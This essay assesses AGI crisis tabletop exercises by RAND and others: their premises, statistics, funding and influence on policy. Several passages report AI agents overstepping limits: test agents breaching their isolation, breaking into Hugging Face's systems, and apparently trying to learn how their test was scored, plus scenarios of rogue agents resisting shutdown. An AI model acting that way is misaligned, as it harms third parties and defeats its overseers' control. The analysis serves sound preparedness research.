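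Premises and forecasts are hard to keep apart in practice, partly because the organisers have views about likelihood. RAND describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and "a signpost on a path to a transformative AI future", which suggests that we may be on that path. In the Ottawa report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that AGI and superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away. They base this on expert opinion, prediction markets and statements by AI companies, and they warn that companies may exaggerate. Their case is reasonable, but it appears in the same document as scenarios set in 2030, and a busy reader may not distinguish the evidence from the premises.

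Repetition adds to the problem because the exercises are not independent. *AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises, and the Ottawa report lists it, along with work from RAND, among its examples of AI scenario studies. An official who sees a near date in all three may think that three groups reached it separately. However, the date in *AI 2027* did not come from games alone. According to *AI 2027*, a group called FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would then improve.

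The best available evidence on whether players change their forecasts comes from the game Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they sped up progress in the game so that participants would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had expected, though they did not originally intend to persuade anybody that the game's pace was accurate. They report that players' beliefs can change a lot and that playing made the idea of transformative AI seem normal enough to discuss openly.

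These impressions concern what players consider possible, not the year they expect it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that many players arrived fairly confident about the future of AI and came to appreciate how uncertain it is. That could move forecasts either way, because a sceptic who becomes less sure would give more weight to early dates, while someone who was certain of AGI by 2028 would give more weight to later ones. The facilitators' experience also suggests that exposure to such games has a limited effect. After years of running a game about rapid progress, they still found it hard to accept what continued progress at that pace would mean, and ChatGPT's release caught them emotionally unprepared.

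The exercises could plausibly shift officials' AGI forecasts towards earlier dates, but nobody seems to have measured this. Organisers could do so easily by asking players when they expect AGI before the session, immediately afterwards and again a few months later. If they also ran the same crisis with two different scenario dates, they could see whether players' forecasts followed the date in the briefing paper.

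### An otherwise unchanged world

The instruction to assume an unchanged world affects the findings more directly. If AGI arrives in 2036, a government might by then have hired a testing team, passed laws on shutting down robots and practised with the companies, or it might have done none of this. RAND's rule leaves out any such preparation, because players face advanced AI with a government very close to today's. They therefore look for capabilities that nobody has had time to build, and report that they are missing.

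In Robot Insurgency, for instance, the rules gave players no reason to think anyone had drawn up a better list of vulnerable infrastructure by the time the crisis began. The exercises' finding that the government is unprepared is fair for a crisis within 18 months, since agencies rarely build much in that time. It is less reliable for a crisis in the 2030s, because the exercises assume the government will be no better prepared by then.

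Extra years may not help as much as this objection implies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments in Intelligence Rising usually fell behind the companies even with a decade or more of game time. Players who acted strongly on AI safety early sometimes turned to other goals in later turns. The researchers also cite history, saying that it took about a century of regulating cars before death rates from crashes began to bottom out, and that social media went unregulated for more than a decade.

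The game is weaker evidence than the history, because its designers built it so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate or invest in foresight. Governments can sometimes move quickly after a shock. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite the 2008 financial crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as shocks that suddenly made new policies politically acceptable. Because governments acted after these shocks, the examples support RAND's belief that crises drive policy at least as well as they support the hope that institutions will adapt in advance.

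Assuming an unchanged world also hides dangers that build up slowly. Besides the loss of manual skills, participants in Ottawa worried that job losses and distrust would weaken society before any dramatic event. Two turns a week apart cannot show such slow changes. A government might get through every crisis in RAND's series and still gradually lose control of its decisions by automating them for convenience.

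### The designers' reply

Designers have a good answer to much of this: a government that can handle a short warning should find a slower arrival easier. The Ottawa report says that governments need to be ready for any pace of progress, but especially the fastest, because that is where they are least prepared. Stronger cyber defences, a team that can test AI systems and a list of people to call would still be useful if AGI took until 2045. Smith and colleagues also allow for slower progress, saying that governments could invest in the capabilities players wanted either now or later, when they become more necessary.

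I find the reply convincing for staff, relationships and legal authority. It is less convincing for technical tools, because software built to analyse the models of 2027 may be useless on those of 2035. A plan for disconnecting data centres also goes out of date as companies build new ones. Someone has to keep paying to update both, and a government may be reluctant to do so if the emergency it prepared for hasn't come.

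A plan for short warning may also leave out projects that take a long time. If players have a week, they will not propose training a generation of inspectors or spending eight years on ways to verify a treaty, because neither could help them. Yet these may be the most valuable things to do if there is time. Exercises with near dates are good for finding what a government should have ready soon, but they tend to miss work it should start now and finish in ten years.

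### What an exercise set in 2040 would change

Role play with a council of advisers does not have to be set in the near future. The American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC, 2024) ran seminar-style wargames to prepare US leaders for events in space over the next two to three decades. Players formed a simulated National Space Council. Much like RAND's players, they came from military, civilian, private-sector and academic posts.

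In an AGI exercise set in 2040, players could not assume that today's laws, alliances or companies still existed. The designers would have to invent 14 years of history, including several presidential elections and the state of Taiwan's chip factories, and players could doubt any of it. Officials would lose some of their advantage over other players, because by then many of them will have retired and the departments they know may have changed. Their recommendations would probably be vaguer, as some of the recommendations in Ottawa were.

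The crisis might be worse in 2040, because capable robots could be far more common in homes and factories, and an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency would involve more machines. But the government could have required safe designs before the robots were sold, and there would have been time to open the new power plants that players in Two Moonshots wanted.

An exercise that jumps forward in time would be better than one that starts in 2040. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Utopia or Oblivion?*, a game about climate change, new weapons in the hands of non-state groups, and changing ideas of sovereignty, began in 2026, then five years away. Halfway through, it moved to 2036, and players had to live with the consequences of their earlier decisions. An AGI version could give officials a budget in 2027, let them choose what to build, and then present the crisis in 2040. This would show whether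 they invest in slow projects when they can. It could also test the AI Futures Project's proposal that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, including what they should do with the time.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

Whether a near date is reasonable depends on which forecast one consults, and the forecasts are about different things.

The AI Futures Project forecasts some of the fastest progress, though its dates for milestones such as the superhuman coder are now later than those in AI 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, tasks would become six to eight times longer over 12 months and 16 to 23 times longer over 18. A system that can now do a day's work could do roughly a month's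 by the end of RAND's window, which is hard to reconcile with technology that has not changed significantly.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions on when general AI will arrive. As of 26 July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. That requires a single system to hold a convincing conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game. About 1,900 forecasters expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. That system must pass a longer and tougher conversation test, answer questions across many subjects, write code and assemble a model car from instructions. The physical task may explain part of the four-year gap.

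The slowest timelines come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveyed experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so these dates may move earlier.

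A RAND session held in October 2026 would be set between October 2027 and April 2028. That is a few months before the Metaculus date for weakly general AI, around five years before its date for the stronger system and more than two decades before the panel's date. Even an exercise set in 2040 would be early by FRI's figures. But most of RAND's scenarios do not require AGI as FRI defines it. An AI system does not have to outperform the best tax lawyers to break into a power station, so someone who accepts the panel's forecast can still think Robot Insurgency deserves attention now.

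### Robot Insurgency and the break-in at Hugging Face

The date of Robot Insurgency passed without anything like the attack on Los Angeles, but the date was a premise for the exercise rather than a forecast. A much smaller event with the same central idea followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was 13 to 16 months after RAND began its runs in spring 2025, which is within the usual 12-to-18-month window but later than the scenario's own date.

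*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test was scored.

Attribution took about as long in the real break-in as in RAND's exercise, where players learn a week after the attack that uncontrolled agents were responsible. The break-in ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. But the answer came from the developer, which had records of its agents' activity, whereas RAND's players mostly imagined a government team or a partnership working it out. Requiring developers to check their own systems promptly after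 an unexplained attack, and to tell the government what they find, might therefore save more time than another laboratory for analysing code.

The events otherwise differed greatly. The July agents attacked one company, while those in the exercise spread worldwide. The July agents also had a known owner that could act to contain them, and investigators could form a view of their motives. The July incident makes it more credible that agents will do serious things their developers did not intend. It provides no evidence that they could survive a worldwide effort to remove them, the premise that made RAND's players so pessimistic in the second turn.

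The resemblance also should not be treated as a successful prediction, because RAND had written nine scenarios by October 2025 and some real event was likely to look like one of them. The incident did prompt members of Congress to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. An exercise set in 2027 that assumed the politics of early 2025 would miss that change, although the bill is still far from producing a working switch.

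### Two Moonshots and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Predd and colleagues published their report on Two Moonshots in October 2025. If all six runs followed RAND's rule, none was set later than April 2027, and some of the dates have probably passed.

A real dispute over whether an American company had built AGI followed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The test is a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve in full, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores on the day of the release. Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of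 the industry's claims, disputed that Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

This supports the scenario's assumption that a claim about AGI could reach officials before anyone agreed on how to judge it. It also shows that the dispute can be messier than the one RAND wrote. An independent tester had examined Astra by the day of its release, but people could still argue about which of the tester's two results mattered. Faster testing would not have ended that argument, because one score measured what the model does with ordinary support and the other measured what it can do with software tailored to it. A President worried about a rival stealing the model might care more about the higher score, since a capable thief could build tailored software too.

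In a future run, RAND could give players two credible but conflicting test results. The argument over Astra's scores does not test another part of the exercise, the fictional company's request for government support. Players had to decide what to offer the company while its claim was in doubt, and a chief executive waiting for an answer puts much more pressure on officials than a public dispute over a benchmark.

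## What the findings of such exercises can and cannot show

Designers set the date of the crisis, write the events, draft the options and choose whom to invite before the players arrive. Afterwards, they decide which parts of the discussion belong in the report. A finding can still be right, but readers need to know how much of it came from the players. Designers of military wargames have argued about this problem for decades, and most of their worries apply to exercises on AGI.

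### What a game is good at finding

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge a game produces "indicative". He means that a game can point to possibilities and to some links between cause and effect. He does not think it can truly predict a war, because thousands of small accidents that no commander controls also affect a real one.

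Some findings are firmer because they don't depend on how realistic the scenario is. In one homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than wait for it to arrive. The best findings from AGI exercises are of the same kind. Players in Robot Insurgency believed that the government had no plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. The game raised the question, but an official with access to the agencies' plans could check the answer by reading them.

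One session is also enough to show that informed people disagree about how to respond to a Chinese AGI programme. Some players in Two Moonshots wanted to race China, and others wanted an understanding with it. Six groups are too few to show how common each view is in Washington.

Running more sessions cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the designers can write one into every session, as they did in RAND's first 52 runs. The sessions also cannot show that a response would work, because RAND's players never see the results of their decisions, and in Intelligence Rising dice and a facilitator's judgment determine the results.

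Before the war with Japan, the US Navy could check its wargames against reality in ways that designers of AGI exercises cannot. It gamed against the same opponent for two decades, changed its rules often and could compare its assumptions with real ships and aircraft. *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), the advocacy group ARI's case for more Pentagon games, credits the navy's victory at Midway partly to years of gaming with aircraft carriers. It also cites Admiral Nimitz's remark that games had anticipated nearly every aspect of the war. But ARI complains that the Pentagon has no good measures of whether its own games are effective, and that their designs are hard to replicate.

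RAND's sessions are not wargames by Rubel's standard. He thinks an event whose only data are the participants' remarks deserves less weight than a game in which decisions have consequences. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) also includes consequences in its definition of a wargame, along with human players, a scenario and rules. The label matters little, since RAND mostly calls its sessions exercises, but its after-action reports are best read as group interviews with well-informed people.

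Adding consequences to a game would not make players behave as they would in office. Rubel notes that players tend to be too aggressive, because no lives are at stake and nobody has to live with the results after the game ends. This may partly explain why no Intelligence Rising team delayed a dangerous system, and why Robot Insurgency players considered electromagnetic pulse weapons. Tecott (2022) makes a similar point in *Article Review 157*, her review of Lin-Greenberg and colleagues. A game may resemble real decision-making more closely than a survey does, but still not closely enough.

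Even so, she thinks Lin-Greenberg and colleagues underrate the method when they advise researchers to use games for explanation rather than prediction. She argues that a well-designed game, repeated many times, should improve estimates of how one factor affects people's choices. Her argument is sound for officials' choices but does not extend to the behaviour of an AGI, because no participant has ever observed one.

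### When every group asks for the same thing

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down infected machines. Suppose that RAND had drawn these groups at random from all the similar groups it might have convened, and that each had reached its view independently. If a share *p* of all such groups would want this, the chance that all four do is *p*⁴. At 40%, that chance is about 2.6%, so a true share of 40% is only just compatible with the result.

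When all *n* groups agree, the exact 95% interval excludes any share that would produce such agreement less than 2.5% of the time. It therefore runs from the *n*th root of 0.025 to 100%.

| Unanimous groups | 95% interval for the share of such groups that would ask | RAND series with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 40% to 100% | Robot Insurgency |
| 6 | About 54% to 100% | Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise |
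| 10 | About 69% to 100% | Viral Uplift |

RAND would need about 35 unanimous groups to raise the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to 90%. Divided results are even less informative. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups discussed the public's reaction, which gives an interval from about 7% to 93% for the share of similar groups that would do so. Counting the 50 players instead of the four groups would not help, because people in the same room influence one another.

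The intervals are also too narrow, because RAND did not draw its groups at random and they were not independent. RAND invited all of them, gave them nearly the same text and wrote up the results. Only one of the four groups consisted of officials, so the evidence on what officials would ask for is weaker still. The interval for one group out of one runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Smith and colleagues call their report "an initial view" and do not claim statistical proof. They plan to look for trends once a scenario has been run enough times. That is reasonable, but a reader who sees that something came up "in all exercises" may forget that there were four.

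A request does not necessarily deserve more weight because it recurs across different scenarios. Rubel criticises a military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up in separate games, because the same senior experts tended to attend game after game and repeat their opinions, and because the games had different purposes. He imagines two games in which several ships of one type sink. If one game tested the ships' defences and the other tested how commanders handle reports, the second adds little to the case that the ships are vulnerable. RAND has the same problem if it counts requests for faster analysis in a pandemic and in a cyberattack as two pieces of evidence that the same capability is needed.

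### Who plays

RAND began its invitation list for Robot Insurgency with officials whose current or most recent office dealt significantly with AI policy. It added agencies whose security work AGI might affect, then policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by other invitees or by RAND's AI specialists.

The method produces the variety that Smith and colleagues wanted, but not a cross-section of government. People who take AGI seriously will often recommend others who do, and an official who considers the subject nonsense is unlikely to spend two hours on it. In a real crisis that official might be Treasury secretary, and the meeting might spend its first hour debating whether the threat exists. So RAND's groups probably start discussing what to do sooner than a real cabinet would.

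Researchers disagree about how much it matters when analysts stand in for officials. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) reports that some scholars think only policy elites can provide good evidence about strategic decisions, while others see much less difference between elites and the public. For the first view, it cites an article whose co-authors include David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, the RAND researchers who object to treating AGI as a race.

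RAND chose its analysts for their knowledge of AI and its effects on national security, which is enough to answer some questions. An analyst can see as well as a deputy secretary that a hijacked robot may ignore a shutdown command, but is less likely to know which department would refuse to send that command. If RAND separately reported what the group of officials said, readers could judge how well the analysts had stood in for officials.

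### Options, revisions and facilitators

Reddie and colleagues ask whether players who choose from a menu, like the staff proposals in RAND's sessions, behave like players who can propose anything, and warn that such design choices could have significant effects. A menu helps a group finish in two hours and makes groups easier to compare, but it also suggests answers. The Robot Insurgency report does not include the staff proposals, but the scenario raised the idea of shutting down digital systems, so the groups' unanimous interest in shutting machines down is weaker evidence than it seems.

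Smith and colleagues plan to give future players more carefully developed options. This should make the discussion more specific, but the results will also depend more on the designers' ideas. RAND could reduce this influence by asking each group for its own ideas before showing it the staff's.

The RAND team made small revisions between runs to sharpen the discussion, drawing on what it had learned from earlier sessions. This is sensible while a design is new, but it makes the groups harder to compare. RAND could use the first run or two as trials, leave them out of the results and then stop changing the text.

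Facilitators can influence a game even more than its text does, particularly when they also decide what happens next. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that common ways of deciding the results of moves become unreliable on novel problems with little experience or data. He thinks this is partly because designers treat adjudicators as impartial when they are the dominant players. Tecott adds that adjudicators often work in a hurry, leave their reasoning unexplained and have their own goals for the game.

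Rubel gives the example of a Naval War College game in 2000, in which a small team of experts played the national leadership. The game's directors pressed them to make quick, aggressive decisions, so the players struck first and won decisively. The verdict afterwards was that fast, networked command was very good, but the directors had removed the slow part of the system by rushing the leadership's decisions.

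RAND's fixed second turn protects its exercises from this error, because the facilitator cannot reward a favoured choice with a good outcome. But the facilitator still decides which remarks to follow up and when to move on, and in a two-hour session some subjects will never come up. In *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021), a study of security decisions in a game, the game masters followed a fixed script as a safeguard, but nobody recorded them, so the researchers could not check how closely they kept to it.

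Intelligence Rising is more exposed, because its facilitators rule on the players' actions and because Gruetzemacher and colleagues both designed the game and wrote the study. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) used AI models as referees to measure how much such rulings can vary. He took 378 actions from nine games about the Hugging Face break-in. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, the referee turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and had each AI referee rule twice on the same actions.

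Between the referee's two attempts, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed when it adjusted a number from a rulebook, compared with 14% to 16% when it set the number on its own. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only eight. A summary of how often players succeeded would therefore have hidden most of the disagreement.

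The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its players followed a script. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent than AI models, and Epstein did not measure which rulings were right. Still, in Intelligence Rising a single ruling near the end can decide whether everyone dies, so the outcome of a game may depend on a ruling that would have gone the other way on a second try. Epstein found that one published conclusion from the break-in exercise was based on only 15 rulings, and he recommends that organisers publish the number of rulings behind every conclusion. They could also record the reason for each ruling or rotate the referees.

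### What goes into the notes

RAND's notetakers record needs that participants imply but don't state. Analysts who watched the session then pick out the judgments they think the decisions depended on.

People in a crisis argue about what to do and rarely stop to specify a tool, so analysts have good reason to infer missing capabilities from the discussion. Downes-Martin also blames unreliable games partly on designers who make the players' decisions the main output, a problem RAND avoids by concentrating on the reasoning. But an analyst whose task is to list missing capabilities will probably find some in almost any conversation. Two RAND colleagues reviewed the Robot Insurgency report, but a review like this is better at checking the arguments than whether a notetaker understood a player correctly. The published report is still inconsistent about how many players wanted secure communications.

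RAND could mark each item as requested or inferred, have two analysts work through the notes separately, and publish how often they agreed. In slides for ISODARCO (2024), an international school on disarmament, Andrew Reddie lists reliance on rapporteurs as one of wargaming's data problems. He adds that organisers often keep their data private and treat their designs as intellectual property, so others cannot repeat the analysis.

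### Who pays

Smith and colleagues name the donors behind RAND's AGI centre in their 2025 report. The centre used income from RAND's operations and gifts made or recommended by these donors:

- DALHAP Investments;
- Ergo Impact;
- Founders Pledge;
- Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse;
- Good Ventures;
- Jaan Tallinn;
- Longview;
- Open Philanthropy.

Several of the donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, have long paid for work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND says that it initiated the research independently and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

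Nothing in the reports suggests that a donor changed a conclusion. The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about racing China, so its results would not please any single camp. But donors can determine which exercises take place. Those who worry about uncontrolled AI have a reason to support a game about it. A donor who thought AGI was decades away might prefer a game in which Washington spends $200 billion on a false alarm, and the players in that game would probably produce a different list of missing capabilities. RAND's statement about findings and recommendations does not address this influence on the choice of subject.

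Government sponsors have interests too. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, stood to gain when European officials in an exercise it sponsored asked for more testing. That request would be more convincing if participants also made it in an exercise whose sponsor had nothing to gain from it.

### Designs that would show more

Other researchers already run cabinet exercises as experiments. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) discusses the International Crisis Wargame, in which experts play a national security cabinet for three hours against a scripted adversary. The researchers vary details of the scenario and measure how teams' decisions about nuclear weapons change. Benjamin Jensen, who later co-wrote CSIS's account of Red Kraken, and Brandon Valeriano ran another game with more than 250 players. They used four versions of the briefing packet, varying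 whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether players could respond with cyber weapons.

RAND could vary the timeline in the same way, randomly assigning groups to a scenario in which an AI system improves over weeks or one in which it improves over years, with all other wording identical. If most groups given weeks asked for shutdown switches and most groups given years asked for treaties, the assumed speed would be the likely cause. With ten groups in each scenario, a difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if nine groups in one and three in the other made the same request, but nine and four would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Twenty groups could therefore detect only large effects, and they would need 200 to 320 players.

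Comparing two versions of an exercise would take a lot of people, but RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year, and military researchers have run wargames at a faster rate. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) describes experiments from 2004 to 2006, each with 20 to 30 wargames played over about two weeks. The researchers randomly divided the games between commanders who had a human staff and commanders who had software instead. For RAND, senior officials would be scarce, and it would have to spread them evenly between the two versions.

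Surveying players before and after an exercise would be a cheap way to measure whether their views changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard whose organisers gave the audience the same anonymous questions at the start and the end. They adapted one question from an earlier survey of AI researchers, which makes the answers easier to compare. Exercise organisers could ask players when they expect AGI, how likely they think a loss of control is, and which capability they would fund first. Surveying another group that read the scenario without playing would show whether the discussion or the briefing changed people's minds.

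Players should also write down some answers during the session, before anyone senior has spoken. Epstein describes a practice from professional games in which participants each estimate the odds alone, then all reveal their estimates at the same time. In Robot Insurgency, this would show how many players suspected China before they began to persuade each other.

RAND could also compare these results with those from an ordinary crisis, by giving some groups a scenario in which human hackers carry out a cyberattack with the same damage and the same uncertainty about who was responsible. If those groups asked for nearly everything that the Robot Insurgency groups wanted, the shared requests would be about cyberattacks in general. Requests that only the Robot Insurgency groups made would be better evidence of what AGI adds.

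None of these changes would correct for bias in the choice of scenarios. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 planning scenarios once used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They propose choosing scenarios systematically. For each of four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks), they set three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. They then rate how useful each government capability would be in each scenario.

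The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities in their pilot, did the rating themselves, and put little weight on the ranking. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules they tried. But when they counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. If that pattern holds, the no-regret actions that players in RAND's exercises agree on most easily may help a little in almost every crisis but end very few.

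## Whether the exercises shaped agency planning

An exercise with weak findings can still influence a government, and officials can ignore a well-designed one. Whether agencies changed their plans is therefore a separate question, and the public evidence on it comes in four grades:

- attendance: officials took part;
- citation: officials refer to the exercise when they explain a view or a decision;
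- adoption: a plan, law or agreement takes up a specific proposal that its owners did not hold before;
- documented link: documents or interviews show that the exercise contributed to the plan.

Attendance shows only that officials had a chance to pick up an idea. Someone may cite an exercise out of courtesy, or because it supports something they already wanted. It is better evidence if an agency adopts a proposal made in an exercise, but the agency can easily have reached the same proposal separately, especially one as broad as testing AI models. A documented link is the strongest evidence, though the documentation usually comes from organisers and sponsors, who have reason to think the exercise was worthwhile.

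Dates provide a simple check on all four grades, because a measure that is older than an exercise cannot have come from it.

### Two exercises that agencies ran themselves

The clearest example of influence comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In June 2024 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which works with private companies, simulated a cyberattack involving an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes a four-hour session at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 AI experts from companies, the US government and other governments. Clayton Romans, who helped run the collaborative, said the agency learned whom to call at each company in an AI incident, and the companies learned whom to call in government.

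CISA was already planning a playbook for such incidents, and Romans hoped to hold another exercise before publishing it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says that the second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. The agency published the playbook in January 2025. It covers how partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with that information. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in the announcement that about 150 specialists who took part in the two exercises had shaped the playbook. *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*, from Cisco, which took part, gives the same account.

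In this case, the link between the exercises and the playbook as a whole is documented. However, neither account identifies a passage that changed, so the case does not show that CISA adopted any particular proposal. The exercises did not cause CISA to write a playbook, and CISA had included information sharing, the playbook's main subject, among its objectives for the sessions. The exercises probably improved the details of a plan that the agency would have published anyway. Comparing the draft that players tested with the final text would show how much the exercises improved it.

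In a more recent example, the U.S. Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 for a half-day exercise, according to its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project helped design and moderate it. In the scenario, an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders can respond. The Army had set the aim in advance of speeding up its adoption of AI agents for cyber defence.

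Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the format as a seminar. Each executive suggested how to handle the attack, then officers and officials asked questions. Afterwards the Army planned to buy some of the suggested tools quickly and test them in two cyber defence units, using money it had already set aside. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, also told his staff to work out how much risk to accept from AI agents in different circumstances, which he called one of his biggest lessons. In a severe attack, for example, an agent might be allowed to act without waiting for a human.

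Eubank's remarks link the exercise to new policy work, but his staff had only begun that work when he spoke, so the remarks do not show that any policy was adopted. The plan to buy tools is weaker evidence of the exercise's influence, because the Army already wanted such tools and the people who recommended them worked for companies that sell them. Eubank said none of the 19 points he wrote down was a product, which makes it less likely that the day was simply a sales meeting.

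About 15 chief executives attended an earlier Army exercise, in September 2025, as guests. The Army says it launched Project ARIA, a programme to bring AI to front-line units, budgeting and supply chains, at the exercise. But staff may have spent months preparing the programme beforehand, so the claim doesn't show whether the discussion changed it.

Both agencies could act on the results because CISA had a draft to revise and the Army had money to spend and a commander who could assign the next task. RAND started its AGI series on its own initiative, so even a player who agreed with all the recommendations might have had no document to add them to.

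### What the AGI exercises reach

The table gives the think tanks' exercises the highest grades that public evidence supports. It includes CSIS's Red Kraken, a game without AGI, for comparison.

| Exercise | Attendance | Citation by officials |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, Day After AGI series | Current and former officials | None known |
| Intelligence Rising | Former officials, at a session in Paris | None known |
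| AI Futures Project | Congressional staff | None known |
| Ottawa workshop | Security and intelligence officials; the Privy Council Office co-hosted | None known |
| European FlowGPT exercises | 45 to 60 senior officials | None known |
| Institute for Security and Technology | People from government attended the symposium, but it is unclear who played | None known |
| CSIS, Red Kraken | House members | Michael McCaul |

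None of these exercises reaches adoption or a documented link to agency planning. Red Kraken reaches citation because it was a public event with named players, so the trade publication Nextgov/FCW could report which legislators took part, and McCaul could talk about the AI opponent afterwards. The officials in RAND's sessions are anonymous and could not cite an exercise without revealing that they had attended.

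Several government measures nevertheless resemble what players asked for, and the resemblance is worth checking in each case.

### The AI Action Plan and the guidance that followed it

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with measures on incident response and model evaluation. RAND had begun its Robot Insurgency exercises that spring and ran them for two months, so an official who had played could have carried an idea into the final draft. RAND's after-action report appeared in October, too late to contribute.

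But the government had both ideas before Robot Insurgency began. CISA had published its AI playbook in January, and the government's AI safety institute was testing frontier models in 2024. On incidents, the players asked for a plan to find and shut down compromised machines across the country, whereas the Action Plan recommended adding AI to existing doctrine and response teams. There is no public evidence that any exercise on AGI contributed to the Action Plan.

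A closer match appeared in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA issued for AI developers. They cover AI agents that act without instructions and undermine their operators' controls. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notifying the government.

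Players of Robot Insurgency would have recognised much of this, but the practices cover only incidents during training and evaluation, before agents could spread as they do in the exercise. NIST presents the document as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation and credits other sources, namely a workshop on AI incidents held in May, existing cybersecurity guidance and the government's experience of testing models. Members of an industry and research consortium also commented on the document.

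The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the obvious rival explanation, but it cannot explain why the work began, because NIST held its workshop two months before OpenAI's agents attacked. The incident may have made the document more urgent or changed its emphasis. RAND could have influenced someone at the workshop, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has required the Pentagon to plan for AGI. A bill that Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025 would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). That December, House and Senate negotiators included a version of the committee in the annual defence bill but named it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025).

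The provision became Section 1535 of the act on 18 December. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) says that the Pentagon had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and that the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. According to the legal website Lawfare, the committee's members are senior defence officials who will forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are doing and make policies to reduce the risks. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline.

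This is the official measure closest to the concerns of Two Moonshots, whose players wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and in China. But Rounds introduced his bill more than two months before RAND published its first after-action report on that scenario. AGORA's database lists an even earlier proposal date for the provision, 14 March 2025, but it lists the same date for another section of the act, so the date is probably that of the bill that eventually carried the whole package.

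RAND's unpublished sessions could still have reached Rounds or his staff, and congressional staffers played in the AI Futures Project's exercises. Neither organisation has named its participants, so there is no evidence that the people who wrote this bill even attended a game. Congress also had more direct sources. Jim Mitre of RAND warned the Senate Armed Services Committee about AGI and "wonder weapons" in March, and the Senate referred Rounds's bill to that committee in July. If RAND influenced the bill, it is at least as likely to have done so through testimony as through a game.

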